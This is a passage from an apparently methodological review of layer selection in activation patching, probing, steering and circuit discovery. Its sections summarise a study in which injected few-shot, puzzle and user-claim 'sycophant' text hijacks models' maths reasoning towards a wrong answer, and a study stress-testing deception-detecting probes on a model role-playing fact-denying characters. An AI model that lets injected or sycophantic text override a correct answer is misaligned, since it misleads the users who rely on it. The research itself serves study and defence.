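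The repeat used a new model but the same 50 worlds. Of the new model's 18 reversed worlds, 14 were also among the first model's 19. At most 10 of the 18 can have been development worlds, so at least 8 were not in the original scan. Xun does not report those worlds separately. The repeat is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one training run, but weaker evidence that it extends to new worlds.

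The repeat supports Xun's conclusion that the effect is localised to the observation records, but not that it is localised to the middle layers. In the second model, every layer from 0 to 6 gave a recovery between 0.94 and 1.04 at the positions of those records. The strong result in the early layers is unsurprising, because replacing the residual stream at all the observation positions near the start of the network is close to replacing the records in the prompt.

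At layer 7, the last layer, recovery was exactly zero in both models. This is probably because no attention follows that layer to carry a change from those positions to the answer, so a patch there cannot work whatever it contains.

### How much the best score fell in brain recordings

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much difference it makes to choose a layer on test data. They studied six networks trained on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They fitted a probe at each internal stage of these networks, for example to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The experiment did not involve language models or patching.

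The study tested every network on three data sets, with both trained and random weights, for a total of 36 combinations. For each one, it compared the highest test score at any stage with the test score at the stage that did best on validation data. The score at the validation-chosen stage was lower by 0.034 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest drop was 0.191, and 10 combinations had no drop.

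In 9 of the 36 combinations, the choice of data also reversed the conclusion. An intermediate stage beat the network's output stage when the researchers chose it by its test score, but scored more than 0.01 below the output when they chose it on validation data. For a network called LuMamba, an advantage of 0.006 on the Alzheimer's data became a disadvantage of 0.139. Five of the nine reversals occurred on the Alzheimer's data. In the other four, the intermediate stage scored less than 0.02 below the output, so the two are about equal.

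An advantage of more than 0.01 remained in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, for the researchers' own network on a task about imagined movements. The same network with random weights had an advantage of 0.183, so the intermediate stage's advantage came mostly from the network's design rather than its training. Validation data confirmed the advantage, but identifying its source required the comparison with random weights.

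The average drop varied widely between the data sets. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much luck alone would raise the top test score if a network had twelve equally good stages and all errors were independent.

| Data set | Test recordings, five seconds each | Average drop | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.075 | about 0.04 |
| Four imagined movements | 1,152 | 0.016 | about 0.02 |
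| Two imagined movements | 2,600 | 0.011 | about 0.02 |

Chance variation in the test scores is enough to explain the drop for the two larger data sets. For the Alzheimer's data, the drop is nearly twice the calculated figure. One likely reason is that the 159 recordings come from only four people and so are not independent.

The other reason is that the drop includes both inflation of the top test score and any loss from choosing a worse stage on the validation data. In the Alzheimer's data, there are only 157 validation recordings, and they come from different people from the test recordings. The 0.034 drop therefore probably overstates selection bias.

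Choosing a stage on validation data is also unstable when several stages are nearly tied. For a network called LUNA, trained weights beat random weights on the Alzheimer's data by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because small changes in the validation scores changed which stage was chosen. Neither figure involved selection on the test data, but a reader who saw only one would overestimate its precision.

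Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they added the validation rule after seeing their first results, which makes the study exploratory. They also say that their probe results on two other data sets still use the best test score, and they treat those figures as upper limits.

### Probing and steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed the depth in advance, at about 44 per cent of the network, instead of choosing a layer from the results. This was layer 14 of 32 in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. They studied directions in the residual stream that correspond to truthfulness, positive sentiment and questions the model can't answer.

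They later swept ten depths to check the choice of layer. Averaged over the three concepts, the probes' AUROC at the fixed layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model, so sweeping first and reporting the best layer would have given almost the same number. The best layer might differ on new data, but with scores this close, it makes little difference which layer scores highest.

The main conclusion did not depend on the layer either. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best steers the model towards it. The best steering directions lay closer to the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment).

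They split the data when they looked for the best steering direction. They compared 14 directions, including the plain difference of averages, with each direction's strength set so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They chose the direction that steered most strongly on one held-out split and tested it on a second. To pass, it had to steer at least 10 per cent more strongly than the difference of averages, and the confidence interval for the improvement had to exclude zero.

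| Model | Improvement for sentiment | Improvement for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31% (passed) | 1% (failed) |
| Qwen | 56% (passed) | 9.6% (failed) |
| Gemma | 27% (passed) | 7% (failed) |

The improvement for sentiment was clearly not just luck in the first split. The paper doesn't list the scores from that split, so we can't directly measure how much the improvement shrank. But for truthfulness in Qwen, using separate data may have affected the verdict. One direction on the paper's overall curve steers 12 per cent more strongly than the difference of averages. A researcher who read the improvement from that curve would have put it above the 10 per cent mark, but on the second split it was just below.

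The sentiment result held up less well when the texts changed. In the main experiment, the directions came from longer passages of the reviews than those used as steering prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, the improvement fell from 31 to 3 per cent in Llama and from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen, and disappeared in Gemma. Rechecking on the second split could not have revealed this, because it contained the same kinds of text as the first.

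### Why some results held and others did not

The size of the best candidate's lead seems to matter more than the number of test cases. Xun's result about positions held with only 17 worlds because recovery at the observation positions exceeded recovery elsewhere by more than 1.1, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The search for eight components had a similar amount of data, but its components were at most slightly better than random ones, so eight held-out worlds were far too few.

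In the search for the professor's influence, scanning 144 sites with 33 cases in each group made it more likely that a site would look important by chance. Robbani's sweep of 32 layers had a similar problem, with only 12 independent pairs for each type of group.

Choosing a layer because of a small lead is harmless when the scores are precise. Sadeghi and Becker measured probe performance on thousands of held-out answers and 1,000 reviews. In one run on Llama, the difference between two directions had a standard error of 0.0023. If differences between layers are about equally precise, choosing the best of ten equally good layers would overstate its score by only about 0.0025. The EEG networks also had stages with similar scores, but the test scores on the Alzheimer's data were so imprecise that the choice of stage could change the conclusion.

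The measure researchers use to choose a layer also matters. Agarwal and colleagues ranked layers by attribution rather than by sign flips, which may be why their flip rates were not generally lower on held-out cases.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. A researcher could test them with one large sweep, repeatedly choosing the layer on a random subset of 25, 50 or 100 prompts and scoring it on the rest. This would show how fast the bias shrinks as the subset grows. Repeating the test with only every second or fourth layer would show how the number of candidate layers affects the bias.

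### How common the problem is

None of these studies counts how many patching papers choose and report a layer on the same prompts, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. They also probably give too favourable a picture, because researchers who recheck their results on separate data are likely to be more careful than most. One example of using the same prompts for both is *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which lists the maximum recovery across layers on its 50 test examples.

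The 42 per cent that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in fMRI papers would be a poor estimate for interpretability research, where prompts usually cost less than scans and there are fewer candidates.

An audit of patching papers could follow the same approach. For each paper, it would record which prompts the researchers used to choose the layer, which they used for the reported effect, and the numbers of independent prompts and candidates. Some papers would probably be impossible to classify, as in the fMRI audit. If the researchers had released their recovery scores for each prompt at every layer, the auditors could also redo the choice on half of the prompts. That would show how often the problem occurs and how much it changes the results.

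## What the chosen layer shows about where information is

Suppose a researcher chooses layer 14 on the calibration split and measures a recovery of 0.60 there on the test split. The 0.60 is a fair estimate of what a patch at layer 14 does. The researcher can't infer from it where the model computed the landmark's city or which other layers hold it, because several arrangements of the information would produce the same recovery.

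### Why a patch can work at a layer that does nothing

Take a landmark with a one-token name. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 works out the landmark's city, attention in layer 20 copies the city to the end of the sentence, and the layers in between leave it alone. A researcher who patches the residual stream at the landmark's token will find the following:

- At layer 2, the patch works because the new vector identifies the landmark, and layer 5 then works out its city.
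- At layer 14, the patch works because the residual stream still carries what layer 5 added.
- At layer 25, the patch fails because layer 20 has already copied the other city.

Every layer up to 20 has the same true recovery, so the layer with the highest measured recovery on the calibration split is a matter of chance. Recovery at that layer will also be high on the test split, even if it is layer 14, which plays no part in finding the city, or layer 2, where the model hasn't yet computed the city.

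Recovery at the final token rises when information arrives there from earlier tokens, which may be many layers after the model computed it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) patched the final token in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, copying its residual stream from one prompt into another. Each prompt contained some text and a request for one item from it. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the second asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. In Pythia-2.8B, patches before layer 13 left the second prompt's answer unchanged ("Bob"). Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the first question from the second story ("Paris"), and patches after layer 27 mostly gave the first prompt's own answer ("Valencia").

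The accuracy of the mixed answer jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, on a scale where 1 is the model's normal accuracy. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model processes the question over several layers at the earlier tokens, and that the jump marks the point where attention brings the result to the final token. The patching curve fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the simpler reading, that the model processes the question at layer 15. The jump is not an accident of one sample, since the mixed answers appeared strongly in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

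### How often the same layer wins

The stability of a chosen layer is how often the same procedure picks it again on resampled prompts. Suppose a procedure picks layer 13 in 40 per cent of samples, layer 14 in 30 per cent, layer 15 in 20 per cent and layer 16 in 10 per cent. Two independent samples will then agree on the layer with a probability of

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

The chosen layer fell within layers 13 to 16 every time, so that range is more reliable to report than layer 13 alone, which would probably have changed with different prompts.

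Bootstrapping can make the choice of layer look more stable than it is. A bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the original prompts, so chance differences between layers in the original sample partly carry over to the new ones. If two layers have the same true effect, the layer with the larger measured effect in the original sample will have the larger effect again in about 75 per cent of bootstrap samples on average, but in only 50 per cent of samples of fresh prompts. Splitting the prompts into two halves avoids this problem, but each half is smaller, so the choice is noisier.

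A researcher can test a range of layers by first defining it on the calibration split, for example as every layer with a recovery of at least 0.30, and then comparing average recovery inside and outside the range on the test split. A higher average inside supports the range as a whole, but it does not show that every layer in the range has high recovery. A very wide range also does little to narrow down where the information is.

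### Hijacked reasoning in Qwen and Llama

Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, tested single layers and ranges on the same data. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama3-8B, which has 32. Tai took school maths problems and added text that pushed the models towards a wrong answer, usually 42, in three ways:

- "Few-shot" prompts showed two worked examples that did the sum correctly but then gave the answer as 42.
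- "Puzzle" prompts gave a riddle with the answer 42 and told the model to substitute answers in the same way.
- "Sycophant" prompts included a note in which the user claimed to know that the answer was 42.

For each combination of model and prompt type, Tai kept 19 to 30 problems that the model solved without the added text and got wrong with it. Tai stored activations from the run without the added text and used them to overwrite the residual stream at one layer, for the first generated token only. Tai tested every second layer and the last one, for a total of 15 layers in Qwen and 17 in Llama. Recovery is the share of problems on which the patched model returned to its original, correct answer.

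Tai repeatedly split the problems into random halves. Tai used one half to define the range, which included every layer with a recovery of at least 30 per cent, and the other half to measure the gap between the layers inside and outside that range. Tai also recorded how often both halves had the same best layer.

| Model and prompt type | Range on all problems | Gap on the other half, in percentage points | Same best layer in both halves |
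|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, puzzle | 10–27 | 32.6 | 33.3% |
| Llama, few-shot | 12–31 | 45.1 | 0.0% |
| Llama, puzzle | 12–14 | 17.7 | 49.3% |
| Qwen, few-shot | 16–27 | 5.5 | 51.7% |
| Qwen, sycophant | none | −6.4 | 0.0% |
| Llama, sycophant | none | 0.0 | 7.9% |

In the first three rows, the gap was clearly positive, and the difference between the best and worst layers was also significant in a permutation test corrected for the five patch lengths Tai tried. Tai treats only these three rows as confirmed.

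Llama's few-shot prompts had the largest gap, but the best layer was never the same in both halves of the data. Choosing layers at random would have given the same layer about 6 per cent of the time. The mismatch probably arises because a layer that is above its own average in one half of a data set must be below it in the other. When several layers are almost tied overall, the same one is therefore rarely best in both halves.

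Qwen's few-shot prompts, by contrast, had the highest agreement on the best layer, but the interval for their gap ran from −9.2 to 20.0 points, which includes zero. A stable choice of layer therefore does not show that the effect is reliable. For Llama's puzzle prompts, the range contains only two of the tested layers, 12 and 14, and an agreement of 49.3 per cent is about what two equally good layers would produce.

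The best layer also changed with the weight precision and the random seed. For Qwen's puzzle prompts, it was layer 26 when Tai compressed the model's weights to 4 bits and layer 20 at 16 bits. Three random seeds gave layers 18, 20 and 26. Tai concludes that the finding is the range of layers, with the best layer as a representative of it, and the data support this. But all the splits reuse the same 30 or fewer problems, so repeating the splits doesn't add evidence about new problems.

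### What the hijacking ranges contain

Two of the three confirmed ranges cover more than 60 per cent of the network's depth, and the layers they leave out are mainly early ones. An early patch at the newest token often has little effect, because later attention can bring the old information back from the prompt. The gap may therefore result as much from where Tai patched as from how hijacking works.

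Layer 27 is the last layer in Qwen, so a patch there can directly change only one token of the response. In the 16-bit run, the patch still recovered 40 per cent of the answers. Changing one token near the start is evidently sometimes enough to lead the model to the correct answer, and this can happen without layer 27 holding that answer.

Tai tested what the patch has to contain by replacing the stored vector with others. The table gives the percentage of answers recovered.

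| Source of the patched vector | Llama few-shot, layer 16 (30 problems) | Llama puzzle, layer 14 (60 problems) | Qwen puzzle, layer 26 (31 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem without the added text | 63 | 38 | 61 |
| One other problem, used for all | not tested | not tested | 55 |
| Random numbers of similar size | 23 | 47 | 39 |
| Zeros | 37 | 33 | 16 |
| Same problem, from a layer half as deep | 10 | 57 | not tested |

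For Llama's few-shot prompts, the content of the vector clearly matters. For its puzzle prompts, random numbers worked at least as well as the right vector, so the experiment is no evidence that layer 14 supplies information about the answer. The hijack may just be easy to disrupt at that layer. For Qwen's puzzle prompts, a vector from one unrelated problem worked almost as well as one from the same problem. That vector can't contain the right answer to 31 problems, though it might carry something general, such as how an ordinary solution begins.

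Tai chose the layers by their recovery with same-problem vectors. If the problems overlap, this favours the first row of the table. That is unlikely to explain a 40-point lead for Llama's few-shot prompts, and it can't explain why the right vector had no lead for Llama's puzzle prompts. Tai suggests that vectors from layer 7 worked well on the puzzle prompts because layer 7 lies inside the range, but the paper gives the range for those prompts as layers 12 to 14.

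Tai also held the choice of two layers fixed and tested each on 100 problems. Recovery at Llama's layer 14 was 39 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the first 30 problems. At Qwen's layer 26, it was 47 per cent, compared with 60, a drop that selection bias and chance could easily produce. In a smaller check, however, the same patch in Qwen recovered only 1 answer out of 20. If the true rate were 47 per cent, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 times, so the two runs must differ in some way other than luck.

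### Facts in the middle layers

The best-known localisation claim is that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts in its middle layers. It comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng and colleagues used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. They then restored one vector at a time to its value from the run without noise. At the subject's last token, this helped most at layer 15, where it raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

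"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also reports a test meant to distinguish layers that compute information from layers that only carry it. A clean vector was restored as before, but the MLPs at that token were frozen in their corrupted state. If later MLPs still had to process the restored vector, freezing them should cancel its effect. Freezing them cancelled the effect for the lowest layers but made little difference for higher ones, and freezing attention did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence that middle MLPs contribute to recall than a sweep of the whole residual stream could provide.

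Meng and colleagues found the peak and measured its height on the same prompts, so the reported height has some selection bias. With 1,000 prompts, the bias is probably small. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average effect at each layer has a standard error of 0.6 points. Even if all 48 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would overstate the true effect by only about 1.4 points. The paper's 95 per cent intervals also separate the peak from layers outside it. The researchers conjectured that the model could equally well store a fact in any of the middle MLPs, and did not claim that layer 15 was special.

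As a further test, the researchers developed ROME, a method that changes one fact by rewriting the weights of a single MLP. Edits at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts, and they took this to confirm the tracing results.

In Zhang and Nanda's comparison of corruption methods, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another subject. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings by creating inputs unlike any in training. When GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, certain attention heads normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. With noise, the heads gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

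Zhang and Nanda found another problem with patching several layers together. Meng and colleagues had restored ten neighbouring MLPs at a time because restoring one had almost no effect, so their MLP peak "at layer 17" describes layers 13 to 22 jointly. Zhang and Nanda compared such joint patches with the sum of the separate effects of the same MLPs. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak. This may be because a joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or because the layers do something together that none can do alone.

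Choosing the layer on the same prompts used for the test caused neither problem. A researcher who used noise and ten-layer patches on a calibration split would find a similar peak on the test split, because the same distortion would affect both results.

### Editing as a test of location

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit. Many studies had checked a localisation claim by editing the model at the suggested place and seeing whether its behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the traced effect is stronger, whether the edit has to be at that place, or whether another place would be better.

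Tracing measures where restoring an activation brings back the old answer, while editing measures where changing weights produces a new one. Even a perfect measurement of the first need not predict the second, and selection bias isn't the explanation here either. One reason is that an MLP at many different depths can add the new answer to the residual stream, whichever layer supplied the old one. Meng and colleagues' evidence from editing is still compatible with this result, because tracing and editing can peak at similar depths on average even if the tracing result for a particular fact is a poor guide to editing it.

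A researcher who wants to edit a model should therefore compare layers by editing them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing experiment on Gemma-2-2B and edited layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most. It also compared eight candidate ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. That comparison can support a claim about where editing works, even if it doesn't settle where the model stores its facts.

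### Readable and used

A probe shows that information can be read from a layer, but the model may not use it there. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compared the best layers for probing and steering in three speech-recognition models, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Bajwa and Poesio made the same comparison for a language model.

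Bourrel and colleagues trained probes to read a speaker's recorded sex, age group or accent at 25 points in each model, numbered from 0. They then steered the model by adding a vector at one of these points, to move its representation of speech from a group with more errors towards that of a group with fewer, and counted the word errors. For sex in the Whisper model, the probe was most accurate at point 9, while steering helped most at point 23. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, the best point was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering, and the correlation was 0.64. They conclude that probe accuracy is not a general rule for choosing a layer, though it can sometimes narrow the search.

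The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 22 settings that the researchers ran again, no improvement reached 0.7 percentage points, and the supported improvements for sex in Whisper were only about 0.2 points. If differences in steering benefit between layers are mostly noise, they won't correlate with anything, even if the model uses the information where a probe reads it best. The researchers disclose that they picked the 22 settings after exploratory sweeps. HuBERT's correlation has a p-value of 0.0014, but this is probably too small if the test shuffled the 25 points as though they were independent, since neighbouring layers tend to give similar results.

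A result from a third model, Wav2Vec2, doesn't depend on comparing peaks. The researchers steered male speakers' clips towards female ones at point 4. The probe at the next point then classified 99.87 per cent of the clips as female, compared with 8.09 per cent without steering, while the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76 to 36.88 per cent. Later layers had largely undone the change by the last point, where the probe classified 40.56 per cent as female with steering and 39.67 per cent without.

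*Encoded Early, Used Late* reports a much larger gap between the layers where information can be read and the layers where it is used. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, played both partners in 28 conversations about planning a research study. The partners' expertise ranged from high-school student to professor, but they never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, where its accuracy was 79 per cent against 25 per cent for guessing, and its accuracy was close to guessing by layer 40. In the patching test, adding the difference in activations between two conversations at layer 8 produced 1 per cent of the full effect on a probe at the last layer, while adding it at layer 36 produced 86 per cent.

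The 79 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many combinations of layer and conversational turn, measured on only 56 cases. Selection can't account for the difference between 1 and 86 per cent, but the meaning of that difference is less certain. The final probe measures expertise at a depth where the study's own probes can barely detect it, so the probe may respond to other differences between the conversations.

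The study also took its activations from the position just before the model's next turn. If the patch changes only that position, attention in later layers can bring the original conversation back in and cancel an early patch, as in Variengien and Winsor's experiment. The model could then be using its estimate of the partner's expertise in early layers at other positions. Patching the layer where the probe was most accurate had little effect at the tested position, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to intervene there.

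### Wordings that the evidence permits

None of these experiments would justify the claim that the model stores the city only in layer 14. The range of layers searched also limits the conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues considered only late layers for their steering tests on sign errors, so their results don't rule out a role for earlier ones.

In the table, the researcher chose the layer or range on a calibration split, and each result comes from the test split. The numbers are invented.

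| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the city at layer 14 | "A linear probe can identify the city from layer 14 with 90 per cent accuracy." |
| A residual-stream patch works at layer 14 | "Patching the landmark's last token at layer 14 restores 0.60 of the logit difference, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.54 to 0.66." |
| The pair-by-pair difference between layers 14 and 15 is reliably positive | "A patch at layer 14 restores more than a patch at layer 15." |
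| Recovery is higher inside a range than outside it | "On average, patches at layers 12 to 18 restore more than patches at the other layers tested." |
| Vectors from unrelated prompts fail at layer 14 | "The effect at layer 14 depends on what the patched vector contains." |
| Freezing the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 removes the effect of an earlier patch | "The effect of the earlier patch depends on MLPs in layers 5 to 9." |
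| Edits work better at layer 18 than at the other layers tested | "Of the layers tested, layer 18 is the best place to edit these facts with this method." |

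## Errors that a calibration split does not prevent

Splitting prompts at random protects the test score from chance effects in the calibration split, but not from errors that affect both splits in the same way. Errors also arise when the calibration data differ from the cases the claim is about, or when researchers repeatedly use the same test split.

### Calibration data unlike the test data

Researchers sometimes choose a layer on easy data because the cases they care about are rare or hard to label. The best layer for the easy data may be a poor one for those cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be, although it concerns probes, not patches.

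The researchers tested existing probes on Llama-3.3-70B while the model played 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, who deny established facts. For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out part of the probe's own training data. This was usually a layer near the middle of the network, but for two probes it was layers 4 and 5. They therefore switched those two probes to layers 22 and 36, which had done best on a separate role-play data set, and reported both results.

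The first of these probes learned from true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The second came from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered with "Yes" and "No". In the table, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Test | First probe, layer 4 | First probe, layer 22 | Second probe, layer 5 | Second probe, layer 36 |
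|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers from the default assistant, false ones from the character | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers placed under the character's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Context makes the false answer more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Character privately believes the false answer | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| True answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

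The early layers were near chance on most tests, but the later layers were not always better. At layer 36, the second probe scored 0.000, which means it separated the answers perfectly but in the wrong direction. The probe was evidently detecting something other than truth.

The calibration task was probably too easy. Even an early layer can separate "Yes" from "No", so several layers may have tied at the maximum score, in which case the rule selects the earliest of them.

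Choosing another layer can't fix unsuitable training data. Two other probes in the study read layer 20. One was trained on simple true and false statements. The other, which the researchers designed, was also trained on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. With both answers under the character's prompt, the first scored 0.885 and the second 0.976. On the formatting test, they scored 0.105 and 1.000. The researchers note that the perfect score is unsurprising, because they built the extra training data to separate truth from obedience.

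The best safeguard is to put some of the real target cases in the calibration split. If none are available, a researcher can test each layer on several data sets that break different accidental correlations, then choose the layer with the best worst-case result. This can still miss a problem. On Gemma 4 31B, another probe was nearly perfect on the last three tests in the table but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

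### One wording of the prompt

The two splits can also be too similar. If every prompt uses the same template, a test on new landmarks can't show whether the result depends on the template.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* tested this with patches at the final token of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model. One family of questions concerned how binding a rule is. A layer passed only if its average recovery exceeded the 95th percentile for random combinations of layer and token by more than 0.05, and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeded the random average.

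| Wording and order of the answer options | Layers that passed | Highest recovery listed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wording, original order | 7, 8 | 0.197 | 0.094 |
| Direct wording, swapped order | 7, 8, 10 | 0.257 | 0.161 |
| "Analyst" wording, original order | none | 0.016 | 0.050 |

The paper interprets layers 7 and 8 as a prompt-sensitive signal about which answer to give, not as a general mechanism for understanding policy. That caution is right, but the evidence that the wording matters is also weak. The main test used only six pairs, and the interval for layer 7 under the direct wording ran from 0.030 to 0.397. A pass under one wording and a failure under another does not establish a difference between the wordings, which would require comparing the recoveries pair by pair.

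A claim about prompts in general needs a sample of wordings as well as a sample of pairs. Suppose average recovery varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.15, and recovery varies between pairs within a wording with a standard deviation of 0.4. If T is the number of wordings and n the number of pairs, each used in one wording, then the standard error of the overall average is

√(0.15²/T + 0.4²/n)

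With four wordings and 150 pairs, this is 0.082. Ten times as many pairs would reduce it only to 0.076, but 12 wordings with the original 150 pairs would reduce it to 0.054. The researcher should therefore use many wordings and report recovery for each.

### Choices other than the layer

A researcher who compares several metrics on the calibration split and fixes one before the test avoids selection bias, but the result may still depend on the metric chosen. Two researchers could follow the same procedure with different metrics and each confirm a different layer.

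Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter for circuits in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Circuit discovery programs search the model's 32,491 connections, or edges, for a small set that produces the behaviour. Mahale varied seven settings, using only options from published implementations:

- the objective that guides the search;
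- the method of ablation;
- the way of corrupting the prompt;
- the metric that evaluates the circuit;
- the threshold that determines its size;
- the prompt template;
- the random seed, which selected the prompts.

Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The program placed 47.9 per cent of the circuits mainly in early layers and 43.6 per cent mainly in late layers.

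Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4 per cent, while fixing any other single setting left it above 70 per cent. The choice of seed made almost no difference, so repeating one analysis on new samples of prompts would have made the results look more stable than they were.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Mahale's 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges all led to the same statement, "early layers" and "distributed", and account for 87 per cent of the times it occurred. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the layer range differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The programs therefore find more than noise, but the layer range they identify still depends on the settings.

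The overall percentages also depend on which combinations produced a circuit. Under one metric, 78 per cent of combinations failed to produce one, compared with 0.3 per cent under another. The second metric supplied 52 per cent of the final set. The study covers only one model and one task, so its 73.2 per cent rate of disagreement is not a general rate.

Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a set share of the defensible analyses, such as 80 per cent, support it. Here 41.1 per cent supported the most common statement. The share depends on which analyses a researcher lists, and a poor method counts as much as a good one. Still, reporting the alternatives is useful, and for a layer sweep it often takes little extra compute, because a researcher can calculate several metrics from the logits of the same patched runs. The researcher can name the main analysis beforehand and report how often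 the others agree with it.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two analyses may select different parts of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this happened when they varied only how common the words were, keeping the discovery method and the task fixed.

The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three samples from each of four word-frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four.

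The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, it averaged 38.5 per cent for circuits from the same band and 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues tested that conclusion by starting with the edges that all five conditions shared, adding the edges found for only one band, and measuring accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band.

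To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules and used ablation to confirm that six of these models relied on different components for each rule. In those six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The method of scoring a circuit also mattered. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit could look almost complete.

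Mahale rejects the same explanation for the GPT-2 circuits, arguing that interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same examples. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of examples, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 per cent for their four larger models, which seems to contradict Mahale's finding.

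Accounting for accuracy largely removes the contradiction. If two circuits are each right 92 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85 per cent, of examples. The average accuracies in the four larger Pythia models, 88 to 96 per cent, would give agreement of 79 to 92 per cent by chance. Makou and colleagues observed almost the same range, so their agreement figures provide little evidence of a shared mechanism.

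A low kappa is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. Average accuracy in Mahale's study was as low as 51 per cent at some circuit sizes, and circuits that barely perform the task can fail on different examples for many reasons. Even accurate circuits that share a mechanism may make unrelated errors, because each omits different minor parts.

The transfer of added edges is stronger evidence, and so far it favours Makou and colleagues on word frequency. Their other causal test adds less. They swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, and the answer followed the swapped vector at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models. But they report the result at each model's best layer. In three of the five models that was the last layer, where a patch transfers the answer almost automatically.

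Both studies could be right if changing the words leaves the mechanism intact but changing the metric selects circuits that do different things. A researcher could check this by applying the transfer test to Mahale's circuits. Similarly, if the peak in a layer sweep moves from layer 14 to layer 20 under another metric, that does not show that the model used a second mechanism.

### Results that a random network would also give

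A result can hold on new prompts and still have nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this using BERT, an early transformer, with all its trained weights replaced by random ones. The researchers gave the network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence.

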